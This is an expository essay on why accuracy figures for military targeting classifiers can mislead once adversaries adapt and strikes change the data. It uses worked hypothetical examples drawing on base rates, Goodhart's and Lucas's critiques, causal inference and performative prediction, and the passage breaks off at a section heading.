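# Validity of predictive models in military targeting when adversaries adapt and actions change the data

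## What an accuracy figure measures and what can change it

Armed forces now use predictive models for parts of military targeting, the work of choosing which people, vehicles and buildings to attack. A model may rate phone users by how closely their calls and movements resemble those of known fighters, or pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image. Its developers fit it to past cases with known answers, test it on other such cases, and report how often it was right. Press accounts of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to rate residents of Gaza as suspected militants, gave an accuracy figure of about 90%.

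A commander who hears that a system was right in 90% of checked cases, like anyone who oversees that commander, wants to know how often it will be right next month. The 90% figure is a reliable answer only if next month's cases resemble the checked ones in every respect that affects the model's accuracy. In war, adversaries have strong reasons to prevent that resemblance, and attacks change where people live and whom they telephone.

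### The measures

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from labelled examples, that assigns a case to a category or gives it a score. A label is the true answer for an example, such as "member" or "not a member" of an armed group. If the classifier gives a score, its users pick a threshold and flag every case above it. A lower threshold flags more members but also more non-members.

Four quantities describe the result. The base rate is the share of the whole population that truly belongs to the category sought. Recall is the share of true members that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly belong to the category, and it is what a commander is asking about when the question is how many people on a list are really fighters. Precision follows from the other three. With base rate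 b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Rare categories are hard to identify because of the term f(1 − b). When nearly everyone is a non-member, even a tiny false positive rate produces many wrong names. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, can still be high. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) gives a medical example. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will be right almost every time, even if its outputs have little or no connection to the disease.

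Developers estimate these quantities on a test set, which consists of labelled cases that they did not use to fit the model. They assume that new cases will come from the same distribution as the old ones, with the same mix of people, behaving in the same ways, and the same relation between behaviour and the true answer. A larger test set brings the estimate closer to the truth if this assumption holds, but otherwise it only gives a more precise estimate for the old population. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the standard mathematical formulation of machine learning includes this assumption, since it treats the process that generates the data as unaffected by any model's predictions. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit or test a model and the data the model receives in use.

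A model can do well on a properly run test and still perform poorly when the data shift. Vandenburgh gives an example, based on a real study, of a hospital that trains a Covid-19 detector on chest X-rays. The negative images come from one public collection and the positive ones from another, and the two differ in how much space appears above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use that space to classify the images. It scores very well on held-out images from the same two collections, which have the same difference, but performs worse on images from elsewhere.

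Philosophers disagree about how much such a flaw matters in itself. Reliabilists judge a method by how often it yields true beliefs, so they consider an odd feature a problem only if it lowers accuracy in real use. Vandenburgh also wants users to be in a position to know that an output is correct, which requires the right features and robustness to changed circumstances. In targeting, the two positions nearly agree, because an adversary will look for features that fighters can change while remaining fighters, such as carrying a phone.

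### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A population of 1,000,000 includes 20,000 members of an armed group, a base rate of 2%. In testing, a classifier that uses phone records has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, so it flags 16,000 members and 1,960 of the 980,000 other people. Its precision is 89%, which a briefing might well round to 90%.

Suppose the group learns or guesses that phones reveal who its members are. If enough of them change their habits to halve recall to 40%, precision falls to 80%. Suppose also that the phones they discard end up with relatives, neighbours and market traders. The classifier then flags some of the new owners, and the false positive rate triples to 0.6%. Precision falls to 58%, although the classifier itself has not changed.

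| Situation | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 16,000 | 1,960 | 89% | 99.4% |
| Evasion halves recall | 8,000 | 1,960 | 80% | 98.6% |
| Evasion, and discarded phones triple the false positive rate | 8,000 | 5,880 | 58% | 98.2% |
| As tested, but in a region of equal size with only 5,000 members | 4,000 | 1,990 | 67% | 99.7% |
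| Users lower the threshold: recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 98.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changes. It rises in the region with fewer members, although a third of the people on the list are there by mistake. In the original population, a rule that flags nobody would be 98% accurate. The results in the last row differ only because users wanted a longer list, without any evasion or change in the population.

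The row for evasion alone is perhaps the most misleading. Staff who check only the people flagged would find the system still right four times in five, a drop of nine percentage points. They would not find the 12,000 members it now misses, up from 4,000, because nobody checks people who are not on the list. The length of the list is also misleading. It shrinks from 17,960 names to 9,960 when members start to evade, then grows to 13,880 when their phones change hands, but all 3,920 added names are wrong.

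### Three sources of change

Data can change for reasons unrelated to the model, as when a phone company closes its old network and everyone's calling pattern changes within a season. The user's own actions can also change the data. After strikes on a district, for example, families flee and sleep in a different place each night, much as fighters do. An adversary can also change the data on purpose, as when a group's leaders order couriers to leave their phones at home.

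How far a past test still applies depends on why the data changed. Slow drift happens whether or not anyone uses the system, and developers can often keep up with it by refitting the classifier to recent cases. Change that the user causes grows with use, and a trial in which the system produces names but nobody acts on them cannot reveal it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this mechanism from all other reasons data change over time. It is the subject of the theory of performative prediction, meaning prediction whose use changes the data or outcomes it predicts.

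Drift may hurt or help a classifier, but an adversary who is trying to evade it and understands even a little of how it works will shift towards behaviour that it misclassifies. Computer scientists study a mild form of this as strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get the result they want. Next year's shift could be far larger than last year's, since the adversary may not yet have had a reason to try.

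The causes can also occur together. In the worked example, the group intends the fall in recall, but the extra false positives among civilians may be an unintended by-product. A list of flagged names does not show which of these has happened.

### Earlier forms of the problem

Economists argued about predictions that change what they predict long before anyone built a targeting model. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, published a book on economic forecasting. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) recounts its two objections. The first was that an economy is too complex for the regular patterns that forecasters at Harvard were drawing. The second was that even a perfect forecaster would fail, because a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern illustrated this with Professor Moriarty's pursuit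 of Sherlock Holmes, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. The chain of guesses has no natural end, and Morgenstern thought that more players made it worse. His claim of impossibility applied to published forecasts of social events, not to forecasts of nature.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, working separately, showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and Simon studied election forecasts, but the argument is the same. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never produces a jump in the outcome, its graph must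 meet the diagonal line R(p) = p for at least one value of p, and publishing that value gives a correct forecast.

In an invented example, an army announces the share of its convoys, p, that it expects the enemy to attack on a certain road. It adds escorts in proportion to that forecast, so the share actually attacked is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the army forecasts 60%, the enemy attacks 30% of convoys, and the forecast is badly wrong. A forecast of 40% is correct, because the enemy then attacks 40%.

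The 1954 result proves that a correct forecast exists but does not give a method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how much the audience will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless a public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

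An intelligent enemy is likely to break this continuity. Suppose the attackers strike the road whenever the army forecasts less than 50% and stay away otherwise. R then jumps from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, so no single forecast is correct and Morgenstern's paradox returns. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, lets the forecaster randomise and proves that forecasts which match outcomes on average are then always attainable, though they may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, the army could announce figures just above or just below 50%, with equal chance. The average forecast would match the average rate of attack, but a driver who reads "about 50%" every month would learn nothing about which months are dangerous.

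In the 1970s the argument moved from forecasts to the statistics that governments manage by. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. People now call this Campbell's law. His evidence was mostly anecdotal, as he admitted, and included the body count in Vietnam. American officials introduced the count as a cautious, verifiable replacement for inflated estimates of enemy casualties. Senior officers then began to judge battalions by it. Having bodies to count became a goal in its own right, in a war where soldiers could not easily tell guerrillas from villagers, and so the Americans corrupted a number that they themselves relied on.

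Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, came out of the breakdown of a statistical relation. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that around 1970 he and colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone should then be enough. Within a couple of years the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime itself, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed.

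The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not adopted as its main gauge, stayed stable. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and the equation for the central bank's chosen measure almost always failed worst. In 1975 Goodhart turned this into a rule that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for purposes of control, the regularity will collapse. He calls it a jocular footnote, and "will collapse" is stronger than his evidence. But general turbulence does not easily explain the contrast between the chosen and unchosen measures. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the regularities are real rather than spurious, and that they depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

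The economist Robert Lucas gave the most exact version of this argument. The large economic models of the time had the form y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), in which the next state of the economy depends on its present state y, policy x, fixed parameters θ and random shocks ε. Economists compared policies by changing x and holding θ fixed. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that θ summarises the decisions of people who take the expected policy into account, so a new policy changes θ.

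Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, output rises only when prices rise faster than people expected. While average inflation stays steady, higher inflation reliably accompanies higher output in the data. But a government that permanently raises inflation to increase output gains no output, because people come to expect the higher rate. A model could describe the old regime perfectly and still be useless for choosing a new one, and Lucas was explicit that poor estimates of the old relationship were not the problem. In causal inference, choosing a new regime is called an intervention, written do(X = x).

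Lucas's claim was narrower than Morgenstern's. He granted that economists who kept refitting their models forecast well over short periods, and that some drift in θ has unrelated causes, such as new technology. He also thought that people's reactions to a policy could be predictable, but only if the policy was a settled rule that they knew and understood. If a policy changes through a series of unannounced decisions, people discover the change only gradually, and Lucas expected their adjustment to be unsystematic and impossible to forecast from past data. He advised policymakers to explain their policies to the public. An armed force can hardly explain its targeting rule to the people it is hunting, so they have to infer the rule from who gets hit. Unlike the consumers and firms in Lucas's models, they also gain directly when the force's predictions fail.

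## What causal inference says about prediction and intervention

A model fitted to past records estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of an outcome Y in cases where X happened to equal x. Someone about to act needs P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if they set X to x themselves. Lucas criticized economists for using observed relationships to predict the results of interventions. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. The frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, but breeding storks would not raise birth rates. The stork model could pass any number of tests on held-out data, because that data would not include cases where someone bred storks.

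### Seeing and doing

Researchers often draw their causal assumptions as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In a graph of army strikes and insurgent attacks, Z could be whether a district is an insurgent stronghold, X whether the army strikes it, and Y whether insurgents attack there in the following month. The army prefers to strike strongholds (Z → X), insurgents attack more often in strongholds even without a strike (Z → Y), and a strike may change the risk of attack (X → Y).

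Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each variable as the output of a mechanism. Here the army's choice is x = f(z, u) and the later outcome is y = g(x, z, v), where u and v stand for everything outside the graph. The operation do(X = 1) replaces the equation for x with the constant 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The arrow from Z to X disappears because the army now strikes a district regardless of its kind.

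In the army's records that arrow is still present, and it links strikes to attacks even if strikes do nothing. This is confounding. The route X ← Z → Y is a back-door path, so named because it leaves X through an arrow that points into X. If adjusting for Z blocks all such paths, and strikes do not affect Z, the back-door adjustment formula gives the effect of acting:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

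The formula compares struck with unstruck districts of the same type, stronghold or other, then averages the results using each type's share of all districts. A raw comparison instead weights the types by their shares among struck districts on one side and among unstruck districts on the other. The two methods give very different results in the invented figures below.

| District type | Struck districts | Later attack rate, struck | Unstruck districts | Later attack rate, unstruck |
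|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | 80 | 60% | 20 | 70% |
| Others | 20 | 30% | 80 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 54% | 100 | 30% |

The average effect of strikes across all districts is zero, although the bottom row makes them seem to provoke attacks. Half of the 200 districts are strongholds. If the army struck every district, attacks would follow in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% of them, and if it struck none, attacks would occur in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The average is zero because strikes cut the attack rate by ten percentage points in strongholds and raise it by ten elsewhere. Striking only strongholds would bring the overall rate down to 40%. The army's actual campaign did some good, because 54 of the 100 struck districts suffered attacks, and 60 would have without the strikes.

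The raw figures are correct. A convoy planner who wants to know which districts are dangerous should expect more trouble in the ones that were struck, and doesn't need to know why.

*Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes adjustment without graphs. The analyst imagines a controlled experiment, then asks how the groups in the real data differed before treatment. With or without graphs, analysts can adjust only for recorded differences. If informants steered the strikes towards strongholds that were already preparing attacks, the 60% and the 70% are not comparable either.

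Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Pearl and Bareinboim mention two independent coin flips. Among pairs with at least one tail, the results are no longer independent, because a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other. Suppose the army's database lists a district only if the army struck it or insurgents attacked it. Then all 30 unstruck districts in the database were attacked, compared with 54% of the struck ones, so strikes would appear to prevent attacks even if they had no effect.

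### What prediction alone can answer

Many decisions need no causal estimate at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, make the best case for this by comparing two policymakers. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, and the other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, each decision depends on

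dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so evaluating this term requires predicting the outcome Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella because carrying one does not affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so the decision to dance depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

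Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who will soon die. They used insurance claims from 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, then checked the predictions on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died in that period. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died, according to the paper's table (its text gives 56%). The predictions didn't require knowing why patients were dying, though the researchers excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them.

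"Prediction Policy Problems" estimates that giving the riskiest tenth of hip and knee replacements to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations, in which the patient dies too soon to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, more than three for each futile operation averted. That error rate may be acceptable when a mistake means a delayed knee replacement, but it would be harder to justify for a list of people to kill.

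A targeting model may be used to answer three questions: whether a person belongs to an armed group (or an object is military), what will happen if nobody acts, and what a strike will cause. The membership question is the most like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the action doesn't change the fact being predicted. A strike next week does not change whether someone is a member today, so the model can use any correlation that predicts membership, for as long as it holds. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* applies Kleinberg and colleagues' approach to a similar civilian problem, predicting whether a patient has a bacterial infection in order to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. A policy that treats as many infections with fewer prescriptions is better however one weighs cures against overuse. Likewise, a classifier that finds as many members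 while wrongly flagging fewer civilians is better, and establishing this does not require a causal model.

A forecast of what will happen without a strike is also a causal estimate, P(Y | do(no strike)), though it looks like plain prediction. In the example, a model trained only on the unstruck districts would forecast a 30% attack rate, but the districts that the army chose to strike would have had a 60% rate without strikes. The forecast is sound only if the records include enough similar cases in which nobody acted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns of a related problem in medicine, where predictions of patients' outcomes can do harm when doctors base treatment on them. It urges hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and outcomes more closely than predictive performance.

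Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires a forecast of rain, from deciding whether to perform a rain dance, which requires knowing whether the dance causes rain. Estimating the effects of a strike is a causal problem of the second kind. For prediction problems, they take the payoff function as known, which is reasonable for umbrellas because their benefit in the rain is clear. An army that knows exactly who is a member of a group may still not know what it gains by killing him, since the group may replace a dead commander within a week, or his brothers may join. Researchers have tried to measure such effects in several wars.

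### Features that are causes and features that are effects

How long a correlation lasts depends partly on the direction of causation behind it. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when it runs from cause to effect and anticausal when it runs from effect to cause. Reading handwriting is anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page, and the classifier infers the intention from the marks. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many machine-learning classifiers are anticausal.

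Most target recognition infers a cause from its effects, such as membership in an armed group from uniforms or calls to a commander. Suppose that half the men in a valley are members, and that all members and nobody else wear uniforms. A man without a uniform is then certainly not a member. If the group orders its members into civilian clothes, half of the men without uniforms are members. In symbols, P(member | no uniform) = 0, but P(member | do(no uniform)) = 0.5.

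Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effects is independent of how common the cause is, so either can change without changing the other. For an anticausal classifier, this means that P(X | Y), the behaviour of members and of non-members, stays the same when the base rate changes. Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives the new P(Y | X). In the earlier example of phone records, precision fell from 89% to 67% in a region with fewer members, and anyone who knew the new base rate could have calculated the fall in advance. Evasion changes P(X | Y) itself, so the base rate is no longer enough to calculate the new precision.

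Developers often respond to a shift in the data by reweighting old cases to match the new mix of features. This assumes covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), which studies prediction from causes and effects together, points out that this assumption is partly causal, because it requires that whatever distinguishes the new setting from the old does not act directly on the features that are effects of Y. An order to leave phones at home violates this requirement because it directly changes such features.

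Causes of membership can also be unreliable predictors, even when a fighter cannot discard them as he could a phone. Having a brother already in the group is one such cause, but most brothers of fighters may be civilians, and a group that learns of the rule can recruit from other families, which also changes P(Y | X). Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues find their independence assumption plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it", but recruiters can adapt to the rule. The most durable features are probably effects that an adversary cannot remove without giving up whatever makes the target matter. For example, the crew of an air-defence radar can switch off its transmitter, but then it is not searching for aircraft. Theorists of causal strategic classification study this difference between changing one's appearance and changing the underlying truth.

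Analysts use invariant prediction to look for durable relations in data. They compare several environments, such as provinces or years, and keep the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that a predictor built on the outcome's direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when features can shift by any amount, provided that the mechanism producing the outcome stays fixed. They also find that preparing for unlimited shifts makes a predictor too conservative for the shifts it is likely to face, so they limit the shifts to plausible variables and sizes.

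In targeting, the proviso is the part of the argument most likely to fail. A relation may hold across five provinces only because nobody in any of them had yet tried to break it. Whether causal features are more reliable on real data still has to be tested by experiment.

Knowing the causal direction does not always help a model recover faster after a shift. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that a model built in the true causal direction would adapt fastest, because an intervention leaves most of its parts intact. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) examined this for one cause and one effect in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They measured how far each model's parameters had to move after an intervention, which largely determines how fast it adapts. When the intervention was on the cause and each variable had K categories, the squared distance was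 at least K times greater for the anticausal model, which is built in the reverse direction.

When the simulations, with 20 categories, intervened on the effect instead, the anticausal model adapted faster under one way of generating the data, and neither model was consistently faster under another. An even mix of interventions on cause and effect still favoured the causal model under the first way of generating the data. But members who hide the signs of membership are intervening on effects, where the causal model's advantage is unreliable.

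### Carrying a result to a new setting

Armies also carry lessons from one province or war to the next. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect transportable if researchers can combine an experiment in one population with mere observation of another to work out the effect there. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age, and a New York population that is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

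P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where z is age and the star marks New York. The same formula applies to the districts. In a new province where only 30% of districts are strongholds, striking everywhere would raise the attack rate from 35% to 39%, although the average effect in the old province was zero.

This reasoning can fail if z is only a proxy for the factor that changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which varies with age but does not affect the response to treatment. For a military example, suppose that in the old province every stronghold flew the group's flag and no other district did, and that in the new province 30% of districts fly it. If there are now fewer strongholds, the four-point rise is correct. If half of the districts are still strongholds but some have taken their flags down, the average effect is still zero. The number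 of flags is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out why it changed.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent differences between two populations in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ. Leaving out the arrow to a variable makes the strong assumption that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If every variable has an arrow, nothing transfers, and researchers must identify the effect from scratch in the new population. After an adversary has spent a year studying an army's methods, it is hard to name many variables whose mechanisms can safely be assumed unchanged.

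Acting on a study's findings can also make the population differ from the one studied. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if a trial shows cholesterol is a good stand-in for heart disease, drug companies will rush to sell products that lower cholesterol directly. This changes how common high cholesterol is and how it responds to the original treatment, so researchers have to reassess it as a stand-in. Goodhart's measure of money similarly became less reliable once policymakers acted on it.

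### Identification before estimation

An effect is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must also agree on the effect. In the strongholds, attack rates of 60% and 70% could mean that strikes prevented attacks, or that strikes did nothing and the army hit strongholds the insurgents were already leaving. Data from a million more districts would make the estimates of both rates more precise but would not show which explanation is true.

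Elin (2025), in *The mathematical machinery of causal inference*, argues that intelligence analysts should draw a causal graph, test its implications, and then work out whether an effect is identifiable before they estimate it. Quantitative analysis in intelligence often relies on recognising patterns, which adversaries can engineer. When observation is not enough, Elin recommends other methods, including the use of mediators, through which an action has its effect, and instruments, which influence the action and affect the outcome only through it. Analysts may also run modest interventions or adjust results from elsewhere.

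Drawing the causal graph before analyzing the data matters because an adversary can engineer a pattern that passes every statistical test. Suppose a group builds decoy command posts and stops its attacks for two weeks whenever the army bombs one. The army's records will show a strong correlation between these strikes and a pause in attacks. An analyst who had to draw the graph first would at least have to propose a reason why bombing an empty building would stop attacks.

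Yet this example also shows a limit of Elin's approach. The strikes cause the pauses without any confounding, so an army that chose at random which decoys to bomb would find the same effect. Even so, the group will resume its attacks once the army has wasted enough bombs. A well-identified effect describes only what a strike causes under the adversary's present strategy. Elin extends the framework to several agents by treating their strategies as interventions, but analysts then need a model of how the adversary chooses.

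*Final Words*, in the causal-models guide *Integrated Inferences*, points out that an identified effect may still be hard to estimate from limited data, and that analysts can learn a good deal about effects that are not identified. Among struck strongholds, 60% suffered attacks. If analysts know nothing about what would have happened without strikes, the effect could be anything from a fall of 40 percentage points in the attack rate to a rise of 60. If they are confident only that the army picked the more dangerous strongholds, at least 70% of these would have suffered attacks without strikes, so strikes cut the rate by at least ten points. A commander could use that answer even though the exact effect remains unidentified.

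### Adversaries who learn of the intervention

The do-operator replaces one mechanism in a causal model and holds the others fixed. An adversary who learns of the change will respond, so the other mechanisms may change too. *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* (Ramiah, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds nodes to the graph for what the adversary wants, can do and has found out. The paper has two co-authors at Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory.

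In their example an enemy agent will try to enter a country through one of three ports, and the defender considers checks at port 1 so strict that nobody could slip through. Some illustrative numbers show how this can backfire. Suppose the agent heads for port 1 half the time, that existing checks there catch 60% of agents, and that the other ports catch 20%. The overall chance of catching him is 40%. With strict checks that he does not know about, it rises to 60%. If he always learns of them and always manages to switch ports, it falls to 20%. In general, the gain from the new checks is

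q[ks + (1 − k) − p],

where q is the probability that he heads for port 1, k the probability that he learns of the checks, s the chance of catching him after he learns, and p the old detection rate at port 1. With these numbers the defender gains only if k is below one half. A standard causal graph, which ignores his reaction, favours the strict checks whenever they cost nothing. Past records contain no information about k, because there was no new measure for the agent to discover. The calculation also counts only captures, so the defender gets no credit if the agent gives up and goes home.

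To make this workable, Ramiah and colleagues assume that both sides share the same graph, and that the adversary maximises expected utility and responds to the defender's choice without first trying to deceive the defender. They consider the assumption about deception nearly automatic when the adversary moves last, but potentially "heroic" in simultaneous or repeated contests, and most wars are repeated contests. The analysis would also be invalid if there were a fourth port that the defender had not thought of. They acknowledge that pre-intervention records will hardly ever supply all the necessary probabilities, so experts must estimate some of them, and that asking experts how an adversary would react is delicate.

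Both Elin's procedure and these adversarial graphs can therefore be criticised because the graph is itself a guess about the adversary. Geraldo Bastías (2024), in *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models*, an introduction to causal graphs for sceptics, accepts that causal inference from observational data depends critically on untestable assumptions, which only sometimes have testable implications. In medicine, relying on such an assumption doesn't change whether it is true, but an adversary can make an assumption false, and has more reason to do so the more an army relies on it.

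Vonk's doctoral thesis, *From inference to influence* (2026), combines causal graphs with game theory and describes further assumptions that wars tend to violate. Standard methods assume that acting on one unit doesn't affect the others, but armed groups under pressure move to neighbouring areas. If strikes drove fighters into the unstruck districts of the example, the attack rates there already include an effect of the strikes, and adjusting for strongholds does not remove it. Most causal graphs also exclude feedback loops, so they cannot represent escalation as a loop. Vonk applied the combined method to the deterrence of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and found that the effectiveness of countermeasures depended mainly on how responsive the adversary was. Outsiders can seldom observe this responsiveness, and Vonk concedes that secrecy and concealment leave little opportunity to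 validate such models.

The objection is sound, but anyone who relies on a past accuracy figure is also guessing about the adversary, namely that he will change nothing that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Drawing the assumptions as arrows in a causal graph lets a critic see them and dispute a particular one.

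A causal model lets analysts test many guesses about how an adversary will adapt. In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) compute guaranteed bounds on a classifier's worst error rate across a set of possible interventions. They describe an insurer that offers a discount to people who have taken a driving class. Reckless drivers then take the class to get the discount, which makes it a weaker sign of caution. In targeting, analysts could use the method to replace a single precision figure with a worst case across every form of evasion they consider plausible. The guarantee would not cover forms of evasion they left out.

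## Theory of data that respond to the model

Analysts must list the possible changes in the data themselves before they can use Wang and colleagues' worst-case bounds. In the theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded in 2020, the change in the data is instead a function of the model in use. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that developers set when they fit it, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that users meet once they act on its output. Perdomo and colleagues note that, in the language of causal inference, D(θ) is an interventional distribution, which describes the data under do(model = θ).

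### Risk before and after use

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for model θ's error on a case z, which includes both the features and the true answer. An ordinary test estimates the average loss on past cases. Performative risk is the average loss on the cases that arise when people use the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z from D(θ).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this quantity in two. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on distribution D, and let φ be the model or procedure in use when developers collected the test data. Then

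PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A test on past cases measures the first term. The bracket is the change in loss from using the new model, and past cases contain no information about it.

The bracket can be positive or negative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. A hospital model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction turns out wrong. Another model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the prediction turns out right and this model scores as more accurate than the first.

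### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit a new one, put it into use and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again:

θ_PS = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)),

where argmin_θ means the value of θ that makes the risk smallest. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

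θ_PO = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A stable model performs at least as well as any other model on the data that the stable model produces, whereas an optimal model performs at least as well as any other when each is tested on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, so that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The constant γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its best θ, and when γ is large, the best model moves little as the data shift. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case changes slightly. If β is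 large, a small shift in the data can move the fitted model far. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when εβ/γ is below one.

The simplest case has a single parameter. Suppose an army forecasts the number of attacks in a district each month and sends patrols in proportion to the forecast. Without patrols there would be μ = 10 attacks, and each attack in the forecast changes the actual number by ε. If the army fits its next forecast to last month's attacks by least squares, then

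θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t).

For this loss γ equals β, so the condition is that ε, ignoring its sign, is below one.

| Reaction | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 6.56 |
| ε = −1.2 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 3.76 | 5.49 | 3.41 |

In the first row the forecasts settle near 6.7, which is 10/1.5. In the second row they start close to the correct value of about 4.5 but swing further from it each month. By month 14 the equation gives a negative number of attacks. Real attacks cannot fall below zero, so from then on the forecast alternates between 0 and 10. When the forecast is 0, the patrols stay in barracks and there are ten attacks. When it is 10, the patrols cover the district heavily and there are none. Every forecast is then wrong by ten, and new data each month do not reduce the error.

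Moving the forecast only halfway to the new estimate each month would solve the problem in this case. Starting from 5, the forecasts would be 4.5, then 4.55, and then very close to the correct value. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also study gradual updating, but their general guarantee for it does not cover a reaction as strong as −1.2.

Retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is not met. If the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, as in the convoy example, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 for ever. Perdomo points out that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold, as school counsellors do when they give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A target list also has a cut-off, so outcomes could jump there in the same way.

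### Stable models that are poor models

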